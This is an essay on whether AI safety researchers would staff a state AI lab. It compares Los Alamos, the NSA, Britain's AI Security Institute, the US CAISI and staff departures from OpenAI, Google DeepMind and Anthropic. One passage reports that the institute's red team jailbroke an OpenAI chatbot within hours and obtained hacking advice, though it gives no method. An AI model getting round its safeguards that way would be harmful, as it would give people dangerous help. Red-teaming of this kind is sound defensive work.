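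The Chicago scientists had little bargaining power by then because their main work was finished, and the government could have gone ahead even if they had all resigned. Bacher and Rabi had made their demands in 1943, before the lab existed, when Oppenheimer needed their help to staff it. Safety researchers who want a state lab to accept limits would be wise to ask for them before they join, or at least before the model is trained.

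### After the war

After the war, scientists left Los Alamos in large numbers. *Fission before Fusion and the Rarity of Atoms*, a chapter of a dissertation on the hydrogen bomb, links their departure to the loss of the wartime mission and describes the site as isolated and secret. The lab had been temporary from the start, and even Oppenheimer sometimes doubted that it had a purpose in peacetime. Some who left may have had moral objections, but many had ordinary careers to return to, and the departures alone can't show which reason mattered more.

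The departures slowed the work. A former weapons designer blamed the lack of staff when the next major series of bomb tests slipped from 1947 to 1948. Preparing for those tests then took people and computing machines away from the hydrogen bomb. Norris Bradbury, who took over from Oppenheimer, praised the men who had stayed in a 1954 statement reprinted in Los Alamos Science. He said they had shown courage in the face of an uncertain future and had neither made demands nor required promises. A director might well value such loyalty, but staff who make no demands provide only a limited check on what a lab does.

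### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb, or "Super", was expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) found that during the war no one at Los Alamos raised moral objections to studying the Super. Edward Teller, its keenest supporter, was even allowed to spend most of the last year of the war on it, although Hans Bethe, the head of his division, wanted his help with the atomic bomb.

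After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some of Truman's advisers called for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The United States was no longer at war, and nuclear scientists were divided over whether to build it. Many changed sides more than once. Fermi supported the weapon during the war, opposed it in late 1945 and urged work on it from 1947. In October 1949 he called it evil, but reluctantly concluded that America had to build it if the Soviet Union did. Lawrence opposed it on moral grounds in 1945 and campaigned for it in 1949.

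People who agreed that the Soviet Union was the enemy thus disagreed about whether the Super would make the United States safer. Some thought it would deter the Soviets, while others thought it would speed up the arms race. AI safety researchers are similarly divided over racing China. Fermi's changes of mind also suggest that a researcher's current view of a state lab may not reliably predict whether she would join it after a rival's breakthrough.

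In January 1950 Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. Some scientists refused to take part, while Teller recruited others by warning that America could fall behind the Soviet Union. Bethe turned Teller down at first, but began to help after the Korean War broke out that summer. In a history written in 1954 and classified until about 1980, Bethe (1982) explained that he had hoped to prove the weapon impossible, which would have made both countries safer. He kept helping after Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design in 1951. Besley and Ghatak's model leaves out researchers like Bethe, who join a project hoping it will fail.

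It is unclear whether the refusals delayed the weapon. Bethe said in *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* that they did not, because in January 1950 there was no clear technical plan and new calculations soon undermined the earlier optimism. He was testifying at a hearing on Oppenheimer's loyalty and had opposed the weapon himself, so he was hardly neutral. His argument is plausible for the period before 1951, when the project lacked an idea more than staff, though with more good physicists someone might have had the idea sooner.

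### Oppenheimer's clearance

Oppenheimer had advised the government against the Super. In December 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the nuclear programme, suspended his security clearance, and in June 1954 it decided not to restore it. The commission's majority said it had judged his character and associations and attached no importance to his views on the Super. But Galison and Bernstein write that his opposition counted against him in the investigation. In 2022 the US Department of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

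After losing his clearance, Oppenheimer could no longer see the secrets he had advised on. A critic of a classified project needs the government's permission to know the facts, and the government can withdraw it. A researcher dismissed from a private lab also loses access, but she can usually look for similar work at a competitor. Someone who loses her clearance may be shut out of every secret project in the country.

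The case probably made other advisers more careful, though nobody can count the objections they kept to themselves. In *The G-Men and the H-Bomb*, Schneir and Schneir claim that the FBI had already silenced atomic scientists who disagreed with the 1950 decision. They list Bethe and several other prominent physicists among the FBI's suspects. But they also list Teller and Luis Alvarez, who both argued for the weapon, so the FBI did not suspect only opponents.

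Supporting the government could also damage a physicist's standing among colleagues. Many physicists shunned Teller for years after he testified against Oppenheimer. Concern for their standing can therefore deter researchers from joining a state project as strongly as it drew physicists to Los Alamos in 1943.

### The NSA after Snowden

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is a closer parallel in one respect, because its technical staff can earn much more at private companies. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents showing that the agency collected far more data than most Americans had realised, including data about Americans.

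Two years later the NSA needed 1,600 recruits, hundreds of them in fields such as computer science and mathematics. It said recruitment had been successful so far, according to GBH's *After Snowden, the NSA faces recruitment challenge* (2015). Daniel Swann, a cybersecurity student at Johns Hopkins University, had expected to work for the NSA but changed his mind, partly on moral grounds. Recruiters met other students with doubts, but also some who found the leaked programmes exciting and wanted to join. The leaks may therefore have affected the kind of people who applied more than the number of applicants.

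Swann's programme was due to produce 31 master's graduates that year, of whom only five were American citizens and so eligible for the NSA. If one of the five refused, the agency would lose a fifth of its possible recruits from the programme. Pay also made recruiting harder. Swann had earned $7,000 a month as an intern at Microsoft, and an NSA official who recruited on campuses considered competition from technology companies a much bigger difficulty than the leaks.

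The NSA lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists between 2015 and the start of 2018, according to Virginia Gazette's *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018). About 5.6 percent of staff in science, technology and mathematics left each year, as did 8 or 9 percent of hackers and staff who watched for cyberattacks around the clock. At these rates, about 16 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second would leave within three years.

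These numbers are modest by the technology industry's standards, and the hackers' rate is close to the 7.7 percent of senior federal managers who left in an ordinary year in Bolton and colleagues' study. But an average for the whole agency would not show losses concentrated in particular teams. A former official said that some groups had lost almost half their people, and another former employee said that colleagues tended to "quit in packs". The NSA's replacements were also less experienced.

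Nobody can say how much of this was due to Snowden. The agency published no comparable rates from before 2013, and the count starts in 2015, so it misses anyone who left in protest straight away. Staff also complained about low pay, slow promotion and a reorganisation that made some feel their work no longer mattered. VOA reported that budget problems had left too little money for promotions. In *NSA Morale*, Schneier (2018) thought the Shadow Brokers, a group that published the NSA's hacking tools, had done much more damage to morale than Snowden.

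After the leaks, the agency's new security rules made it harder for staff to get the data they needed, and its search for other leakers spread suspicion. A state AI lab whose model weights were stolen would probably tighten its rules in the same way, and might lose people who had never objected to its mission.

Many people stayed at the NSA for work they couldn't do elsewhere. Daniel Ennis, who had run its threat operations centre, gave this as a reason to expect the agency to recover. Hackers who want to break into foreign governments' networks lawfully have to work for the state, because private companies aren't allowed to do it. A state AI lab would have the same advantage only if it could offer safety researchers models or information that no private lab had.

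## Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both hire technical staff to test frontier AI models. Neither is a state lab, because neither builds such models, but both compete with private labs for staff. Each began in November 2023 as an "AI Safety Institute", and each government dropped "safety" from the name in 2025. The British institute has since received more money and continued to publish research. The American centre lost two directors within four months in 2026 and stopped publishing its evaluations.

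### Who joined the British institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at Downing Street. He later told The New York Times that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. That November he announced Britain's AI institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The institute is a directorate of the government's science department, so its researchers work in the civil service. By May 2026 it had £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. In October the government promised another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

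Estimates of the institute's size differ. The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees in May 2026. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist, gives about 100 technical experts among 200 staff. The two figures agree if the newspaper counted only technical staff. The 2025 count of safety researchers included only 50 at the institute, perhaps because it excluded some of the engineers and security specialists. If 100 is right, the institute took about two and a half years to build a technical staff the size of the 100-person safety team that a state lab might want.

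The institute paid far less than private labs. According to The New York Times, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty", though the newspaper doesn't say how many. Staff came from technology companies, universities and the British intelligence agencies. Xander Davies, an American computer scientist who had studied at Harvard, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. At 25 he was leading its red team, which attacks AI models to find their weaknesses. Geoffrey Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he became a research director at the institute and later its chief scientist.

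Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic but sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026. Before allowing for the new shares the company issued, $1,000 of stock from early 2023 could have grown to as much as $225,000. Hogarth, whose loss was larger than most safety researchers will ever face, called the decision "expensive" but right.

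### What the work offers

The red team tries to make models do what their developers have trained them to refuse. Davies and his colleagues got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice from it. They report such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them, and then they attack again. The institute says it has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

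Work at the British institute gives staff access to models from competing companies, whereas a researcher at a private lab mostly sees her own employer's. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it, and it published its results six days after the announcement. But companies don't tell the institute how they train their leading models, and it has no legal power to make them change anything.

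Recruits also get access to politicians. *Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations*, an early 2026 job advert from the AI Security Institute, promises "direct lines to No. 10". Irving says that in his first days at the institute, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul.

In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons for his move. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI, so governments needed to understand the risks and help companies coordinate. He also expected to have more influence at the institute than on a private lab's safety team, because so few senior researchers did technical work close to policy. He asked many people for advice before deciding, and all but one favoured the institute.

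He had a fair amount of freedom too. Before joining, he asked what he would work on if others were already running the tests. When someone asked what he thought, he filled a whiteboard with topics. He later worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Another of his reasons would count against a state lab. Irving wrote that technical safety work inside private labs also speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits often outweighed this drawback, but he found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day". At the institute he felt relieved to be doing work he was confident was good, which was possible because the institute doesn't build frontier models. A state lab would build them, so a researcher with the same worry might feel no better there than at Anthropic or DeepMind.

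Two years later, in *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) called one of his original beliefs "a bad take". He had assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which have the newest models and the computing power. Some experiments need full access to a frontier model's internals or very large training runs, but he thinks company safety teams follow a narrow set of strategies, partly because of groupthink, and that independent researchers can try others.

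He also argues that some of the institute's work is valuable because the institute belongs to the government, and some because it is an independent research organisation full of talented people. A safety team inside a state lab would also belong to the government, but it would not be independent, since it would depend on the organisation whose models it was judging. It could, however, have the access to training methods that the institute lacks. The institute's record is therefore better evidence that researchers will work for a government than that they would work for a state-owned frontier developer.

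### Irving's case for government posts

By June 2026 Irving had left the institute and was urging others to join governments. Reed (2026) asked him in an interview whether researchers worried about safety were wrong to stay at private labs. Irving answered that on the margin they were, and that "many of them should leave and join governments".

Irving used "on the margin" to mean the effect of one more person moving, given where everyone works now. Private labs already employ many safety researchers, so another one adds less there than in government or at a nonprofit. He said that a mass move from the labs to government would probably be bad. In 2024 he had likewise written that it would be a mistake for all technical safety researchers to work close to policy.

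He expected an objection from researchers who think nobody else is pursuing their agenda. He said they should think of themselves more broadly, as people who know a lot about safety and could advise on many questions. If they left, their old lab would probably take up some of their work.

His argument depends on how crowded each employer is. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a team's work grows with the square root of its size. A researcher who moves from a team of 200 to one of 50 would double what she adds, while one who moves from a team of 40 to one of 50 would add about 11 percent less. OpenAI has about 200 safety staff on Olson's broad definition. On the narrower count, Anthropic has 40 safety researchers and the British institute has 50, so moving from Anthropic to the institute would be slightly worse than staying, on this measure alone.

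Irving can reply that an hour spent advising a government is worth more than an hour of research at a private lab, whatever the size of the teams. He told Reed that the institute was close to national security agencies and policymakers, and that some governments listen only to other governments. He also said that when institute staff presented their own research abroad alongside results from independent testing groups, foreign officials took the combined findings more seriously than they would have taken those groups alone. This is plausible, but Irving was one of the presenters.

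He was also recruiting for his new nonprofit, Resolution, at the time of the interview, and in his farewell post he asked experienced researchers to contact him about jobs at the institute. His advice still went partly against his interest, since a researcher who joined a government would be one fewer candidate for Resolution.

Irving was describing what researchers ought to do, and he would have had less reason to press the point if many were already leaving private labs for government. His argument also does not favour a state lab in particular. A large safety team there would have diminishing returns too, and someone who wanted to advise ministers might do it better from a small institute.

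### Departures and vacancies

Irving left the institute amicably. He called it his favourite job to date, said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons, and stayed on as an adviser. That role and his efforts to recruit a successor make a hidden quarrel unlikely, though family reasons can be a cover story, as they were when Rotblat left Los Alamos.

Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, gave up her full-time post at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became the institute's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Reed, who interviewed Irving, had tested models at the institute before joining the think tank GovAI and then 80,000 Hours, which produces the podcast. Wallich, another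 former staff member, had helped develop AI training that reached more than 400 civil servants. He now manages a safety research fellowship at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

None of the four went to a private lab, but they are visible because they held senior posts or speak in public. A tester who quietly took a job at OpenAI would be much harder to find. Four departures also can't show what share of the staff leaves each year. If most people join for only two years, about half would leave every year even if all were happy, and a team of 100 would need about 50 replacements a year.

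The New York Times described recruiting as a challenge in May 2026 and pointed to the pay ceiling. Wallich, whose fellowship aims to ease hiring bottlenecks across AI safety, warns that public bodies' safety staff and budgets aren't growing as fast as private AI research. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute's careers page listed no open technical roles, though an employer with many unfilled posts would usually advertise them. The institute may recruit in rounds, or a lack of money and approved posts may have limited its hiring more than a lack of candidates.

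On 12 October the AI Security Institute listed eight openings, at least four of which invited expressions of interest rather than applications for a defined job. One was for a research director, the level at which Irving had appealed for candidates in May. That listing fits the general shortage of experienced safety researchers, but it doesn't prove that a post was vacant, because the institute may always be glad to hear from candidates at that level.

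### The American centre loses two directors

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, which set up CAISI's predecessor at President Biden's direction. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes his promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre would still test commercial AI systems but would also try to "enhance U.S. innovation".

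In April 2026 the government chose Collin Burns, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He was the kind of recruit a state lab would want, but he was gone within days, and there are two accounts of why.

According to Washington Post reporting quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), Burns started work on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. The newspaper's anonymous sources said officials were concerned about his time at Anthropic, then in a dispute with the administration. Mitchell, who cited unnamed sources, reported that Burns was still onboarding when the Commerce Department selected Chris Fall for the post. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

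The accounts of whether Burns had started may differ less than they seem to, since a new official can spend his first week on onboarding. They differ more about who made the decision, for which the department gave no reason. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* later described the director as hired and then fired within days.

Either version would worry a researcher at a private lab who was considering a government job. She wouldn't get back any unvested shares she gave up if the government changed its mind a week later. If the press account is right, experience at the wrong company could also disqualify her. Hogarth removed his financial link to Anthropic by selling his shares, but Burns couldn't have solved his problem that way because the reported objection was to where he had worked.

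Fall had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research. He resigned in July 2026 after about three months (Mitchell, 2026, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*). The Commerce Department confirmed his departure but did not explain it (Johnson, *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, also became acting head of the centre.

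Meanwhile, the centre's testing had become more important. Johnson reports that the White House had come to rely on it to help identify new models that were much more capable than existing ones. When the government briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, the company said that the centre's researchers had tested its safeguards and considered them extremely strong. The technical staff evidently kept working through changes of leadership, much as most federal employees in Bolton and colleagues' study do after an election. The Associated Press reports departures from the centre but gives no number, so outsiders cannot tell how many testers have left.

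### An order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Treasury Secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced AI models. The NSA director was to decide when AI developers and researchers could see the results. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI.

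Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. In the letter (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he praised the centre for exposing security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so that American businesses could avoid them. He argued that publishing findings helps other researchers, and that the NSA and the centre could work side by side. He asked the administration to let the centre publish "to the extent possible".

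Budd's letter relies on press reports and doesn't prove there was a formal order, but later events support the reports. According to the Associated Press, members of Congress were asking by August why the centre had suddenly stopped releasing its evaluations, and it had not resumed releasing them by early November. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

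For a researcher at the centre, this was mission drift in the ordinary sense. She might have accepted a government salary partly because she could publish, as Stern's biologists did, then lost that freedom with no rise in pay. Her tests could still influence officials in private, but outside researchers could no longer check her methods.

Secrecy can also be justified. A detailed report on how well a model attacks computer networks could help criminals choose a tool, and the British institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Its staff can still publish a good deal, including the Mythos results and a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

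By November the government had renamed the centre again, this time as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It still had no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would soften or suppress findings that embarrassed AI companies. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring the centre more attention and money.

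### Why two public employers diverged

Both organisations belong to states, so public ownership alone can't explain the difference between them, and neither can the change of name in 2025. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025), the British government dropped bias, copyright and free speech from the institute's remit and turned it towards national security, which drew criticism from the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. Researchers who had joined to study bias lost their mission as much as anyone in Washington did, but those who had joined to study catastrophic risks could carry on, and Irving did so for more than a year after the change. In Besley and Ghatak's terms, θ fell for some staff but hardly changed for the people the institute most wanted to keep.

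Sunak, a Conservative, started the British institute, and the two Labour prime ministers since, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, have both kept it. In the United States, the first change of party brought a new name and a purpose that the Commerce Secretary defined against the old one. But the British institute has not operated under a government that thought AI warnings were a hoax. Cross-party agreement may have protected it more than its design did, and that agreement could end.

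The two bodies seem to differ in how much politics affects their daily decisions. Irving found that friction with the rest of government fell over time, because good results earned the institute more freedom. CAISI's testing also became more important, but its staff got less freedom to publish and more attention from the White House. Britain plans to give its next body even more independence. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, a government announcement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, describes an independent nonprofit with £100 million of public money that will use AI to detect and counter biological threats. The government cites the AI Security Institute as its model for attracting technical talent. Ministers evidently think autonomy helps recruitment, although they also want the nonprofit to attract philanthropic money.

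A simpler explanation for much of this is funding. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, which would be around $80 million. If CAISI spent everything on salaries at the ordinary federal ceiling of $197,200, it could employ about 50 people, with nothing left for computers or offices. The British institute, spending its whole budget the same way, could employ more than 400 at its top package. Even with a stable mission and full freedom to publish, CAISI would have been a much smaller employer. Low funding could also have driven people away by leaving too few colleagues and too little computing power for serious research, though it would not explain the removal of Burns.

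The American troubles may also owe a lot to the dispute between the administration and Burns's former employer in the spring of 2026. A director from another company might have lasted. Britain had no comparable dispute with a leading lab. Its institute also gained from early hires such as Irving, whose reputation probably drew others, so its success may be partly due to luck as well as policy.

The evidence is uneven. Much of the praise for the British institute comes from people with a reason to promote it. In *Our 2025 year in review*, its director, Beaumont (2025), described recruits who had "answered the call", and Irving's 2024 essay ends with an appeal to apply. Criticism of the American centre comes largely from journalists and from anonymous former officials, who told Associated Press that they feared repercussions for those still working there. Their fear is a bad sign for an employer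 whose staff have to report unwelcome results, but unhappy employees at the British institute may not have spoken to a reporter.

Monthly staff numbers from both bodies would help distinguish between these explanations. If CAISI's testers left mainly after June 2025, the change of mission would be the most likely cause. A wave of departures after June 2026 would suggest secrecy, and a steady loss throughout would suggest pay or short contracts. The centre has not published these figures, and the British institute's vacancy lists cannot replace them.

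## Private labs: what safety staff did when the mission came into doubt

Safety researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already work for companies that say they want AI to be safe. They can study the newest models before outsiders see them, and many of the people whose opinions they value are their colleagues. To recruit them, a state lab would have to offer something better or wait for them to lose faith in their employers. Safety staff have publicly lost faith in private labs several times since 2020. The best known of them moved to another private lab, founded one or joined a nonprofit.

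### What a state lab would have to match

John Hallard, who did technical work at a frontier lab for a few years, compares such labs in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* to professional sports teams, which depend on how particular people play together. Much of what the staff know is unwritten, and they often can't explain why one training run succeeds and another disappoints. Meta hired star researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars, but Hallard wrote in early 2026 that the company had still not rejoined the leading American labs. A government that recruited a hundred well-regarded researchers one at a time could also fall short.

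Money is also a weaker incentive than it looks. Hallard points out that OpenAI attracted leading researchers as a nonprofit, when it offered little prospect of wealth. Many core researchers are now worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so he thinks they care more about the mission, prestige and interesting problems than about another million.

Pride in the work keeps people at private labs too. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026) that colleagues had long been proud of "doing AI for good". The researcher now feared that improvements made with that aim would help the military harm people.

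### Who stays and who moves

In 2025, the venture capital firm SignalFire published the best-known figures on retention. It estimated that 80 percent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 percent at DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta. If departures were spread evenly over the two years, Anthropic lost about 11 percent of these recruits a year and OpenAI about 18 percent. Both rates are higher than the 8 or 9 percent of hackers who left the NSA each year, though the NSA's figure includes long-serving staff, who are usually less likely to leave than recent recruits.

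SignalFire tracks careers through public professional profiles, which people update late or not at all. It invests in start-ups and uses the same data to help them recruit, so it benefits from publicity about its findings. The profiles cover many kinds of staff, not just safety researchers, and don't show why anyone left. Anthropic's early recruits also held shares that were rising fast in value, so its high retention may be due as much to money as to mission.

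The firm also reported that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way, and about eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare raw counts of moves, they partly reflect company size. For example, if OpenAI had employed three times as many engineers as Anthropic, an OpenAI engineer would have been only about 2.7 times as likely to switch as an Anthropic engineer.

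At SignalFire's turnover rates, about ten of the 85 safety researchers counted at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025 would leave each year. A state lab that wanted a hundred experienced people would need either many years of ordinary turnover or a crisis at one of these companies.

### The founding of Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left in late 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues, including his sister Daniela, the policy specialist Jack Clark and the interpretability pioneer Chris Olah. Hallard attributes the split to disagreements about safety. Dario Amodei has denied in interviews that the group left because of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft. He said it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

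This is close to the sorting that Besley and Ghatak predict, except that no existing employer had the mission these researchers wanted, so they had to create one. They needed investors, computing power and the legal right to build frontier models. A dissatisfied group at a state lab could do the same only if private development remained lawful. The founders' departure also added a competitor to a race that many safety researchers considered dangerous.

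### Seven hundred signatures in a weekend

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within the week, and the signatories stayed.

The letter's signatories accused the board of undermining the nonprofit's mission, and the board never gave staff a detailed explanation for dismissing Altman. The letter was therefore not simply a vote for profit over safety, although it is sometimes taken as one because the board's duty was to the mission and not to investors. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, publicly called on the board to resign. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he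 had voted to dismiss Altman. Staff also had financial reasons to sign, since a planned sale of their shares was in doubt, and those who hesitated could see that almost everyone else was signing.

The threat was believable because Microsoft would have hired the whole staff, so nobody would have had to search for work alone or lose their colleagues. A government that nationalised a lab and removed a popular chief executive could face a similar threat from the staff if another company were free to hire them all. The risk would be much lower for a government that had banned private frontier labs.

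### The safety departures of 2024

Leike resigned six months after siding with Altman. He was one of several OpenAI staff working on safety or preparing for very powerful AI who left that year.

| Person and month of departure | Next move | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, governance researcher, April | Started a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress | Had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly |
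| Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist, May | Co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a start-up | A project that mattered to him personally; he praised OpenAI |
| Jan Leike, co-leader of the Superalignment team, May | Anthropic | Products had taken priority over safety, and his team struggled to get computing power |
| John Schulman, co-founder, August | Anthropic, which he left about six months later | Wanted to focus on alignment and hands-on research; he said OpenAI had supported such work |
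| Miles Brundage, policy adviser, October | Independent policy research | Wanted more independence and freedom to publish |

Only Kokotajlo and Leike openly blamed the company. Schulman said explicitly that he was not leaving for lack of support, and Brundage wanted to publish freely, much like the biologists Stern studied. Counting all five departures as protests would include three people who didn't say they were protesting, though some of them may have kept their criticism private.

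Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI's staff working on the long-term risks of AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. He was a critic of the company, but he had worked there and knew the people. At SignalFire's rate for OpenAI, a group that size would lose only about five people in a whole year, far fewer than fourteen. Something beyond ordinary turnover was probably driving them out, even if the reasons varied.

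He also refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back staff's vested shares. His choice shows that some safety researchers will give up very large sums over a loss of trust, but it is little evidence of how many would.

None of the five went to a government, although Britain and the United States had both set up AI safety institutes by then. Leike and Schulman chose Anthropic, the private lab whose mission seemed closest to their own, which could also offer them frontier models and a high salary. A state lab would probably have to compete with Anthropic for the next group of dissatisfied researchers.

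### What the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic

The Department of War's 2026 dispute with Anthropic is the closest recent test of how AI researchers react to state direction. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first frontier AI company on its classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, by Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department insisted on "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

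Both sides could say they wanted only lawful uses, because American law permits more surveillance than many people assume. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. A promise to obey the law would therefore not have given Anthropic what it wanted.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a chronology from the later court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he met Amodei and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to change its terms. Using the act would have treated Claude as essential to national defence, but officials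 soon declared it a danger.

On 27 February President Trump and Hegseth announced that the government would remove Anthropic from its supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for companies linked to foreign adversaries. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use Claude in their work for the department either.

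Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued on CNBC that the department's supply chain consists largely of weapons developers, so a product they can't use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also rule out battlefield management, a wider restriction than the two limits Anthropic describes. The military still used Claude to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed.

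### How staff at OpenAI and Google responded

By 27 February more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). They asked their leaders to "continue to refuse" the department's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures, almost 400 from Google. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported that more than 100 Google AI staff also wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits on Gemini models.

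OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and an all-staff meeting (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*). The company said publicly that it shared Anthropic's limits but agreed to "all lawful use". Some staff objected and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman later apologised for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. Employees and customers together could evidently still influence the company a little, but not enough to make it withdraw.

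Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". OpenAI defended the agreement in a statement, according to The Next Web (2026). Kalinowski was a senior technical employee but not a safety researcher, as she had built a laboratory where staff trained a robotic arm to do household tasks.

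*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the open letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, also filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuits. They signed in a personal capacity and warned that punishing a leading AI company would harm American competitiveness. Someone who favours military AI could make the same argument, so the brief is weaker evidence of its signatories' views on weapons than the letter is.

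Google then agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about 1,000 had signed by early May. The contract states that the technology "is not intended" for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight. Experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research institute LawAI, thought the contract also required Google to remove technical safeguards that blocked a lawful use. OpenAI's terms seemed stricter to him, but OpenAI had published less of its contract.

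Alex Turner, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to stop the company's deal with the Pentagon. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he writes that his campaign began in January, after federal immigration and security officers shot two people dead. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies responsible, then turned to the Pentagon contract. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he says he wanted ethical commitments that would "hold under pressure". He resigned because he believed the company had broken its founding promise about weapons, and said the silence of AI ethics leaders had hurt him most.

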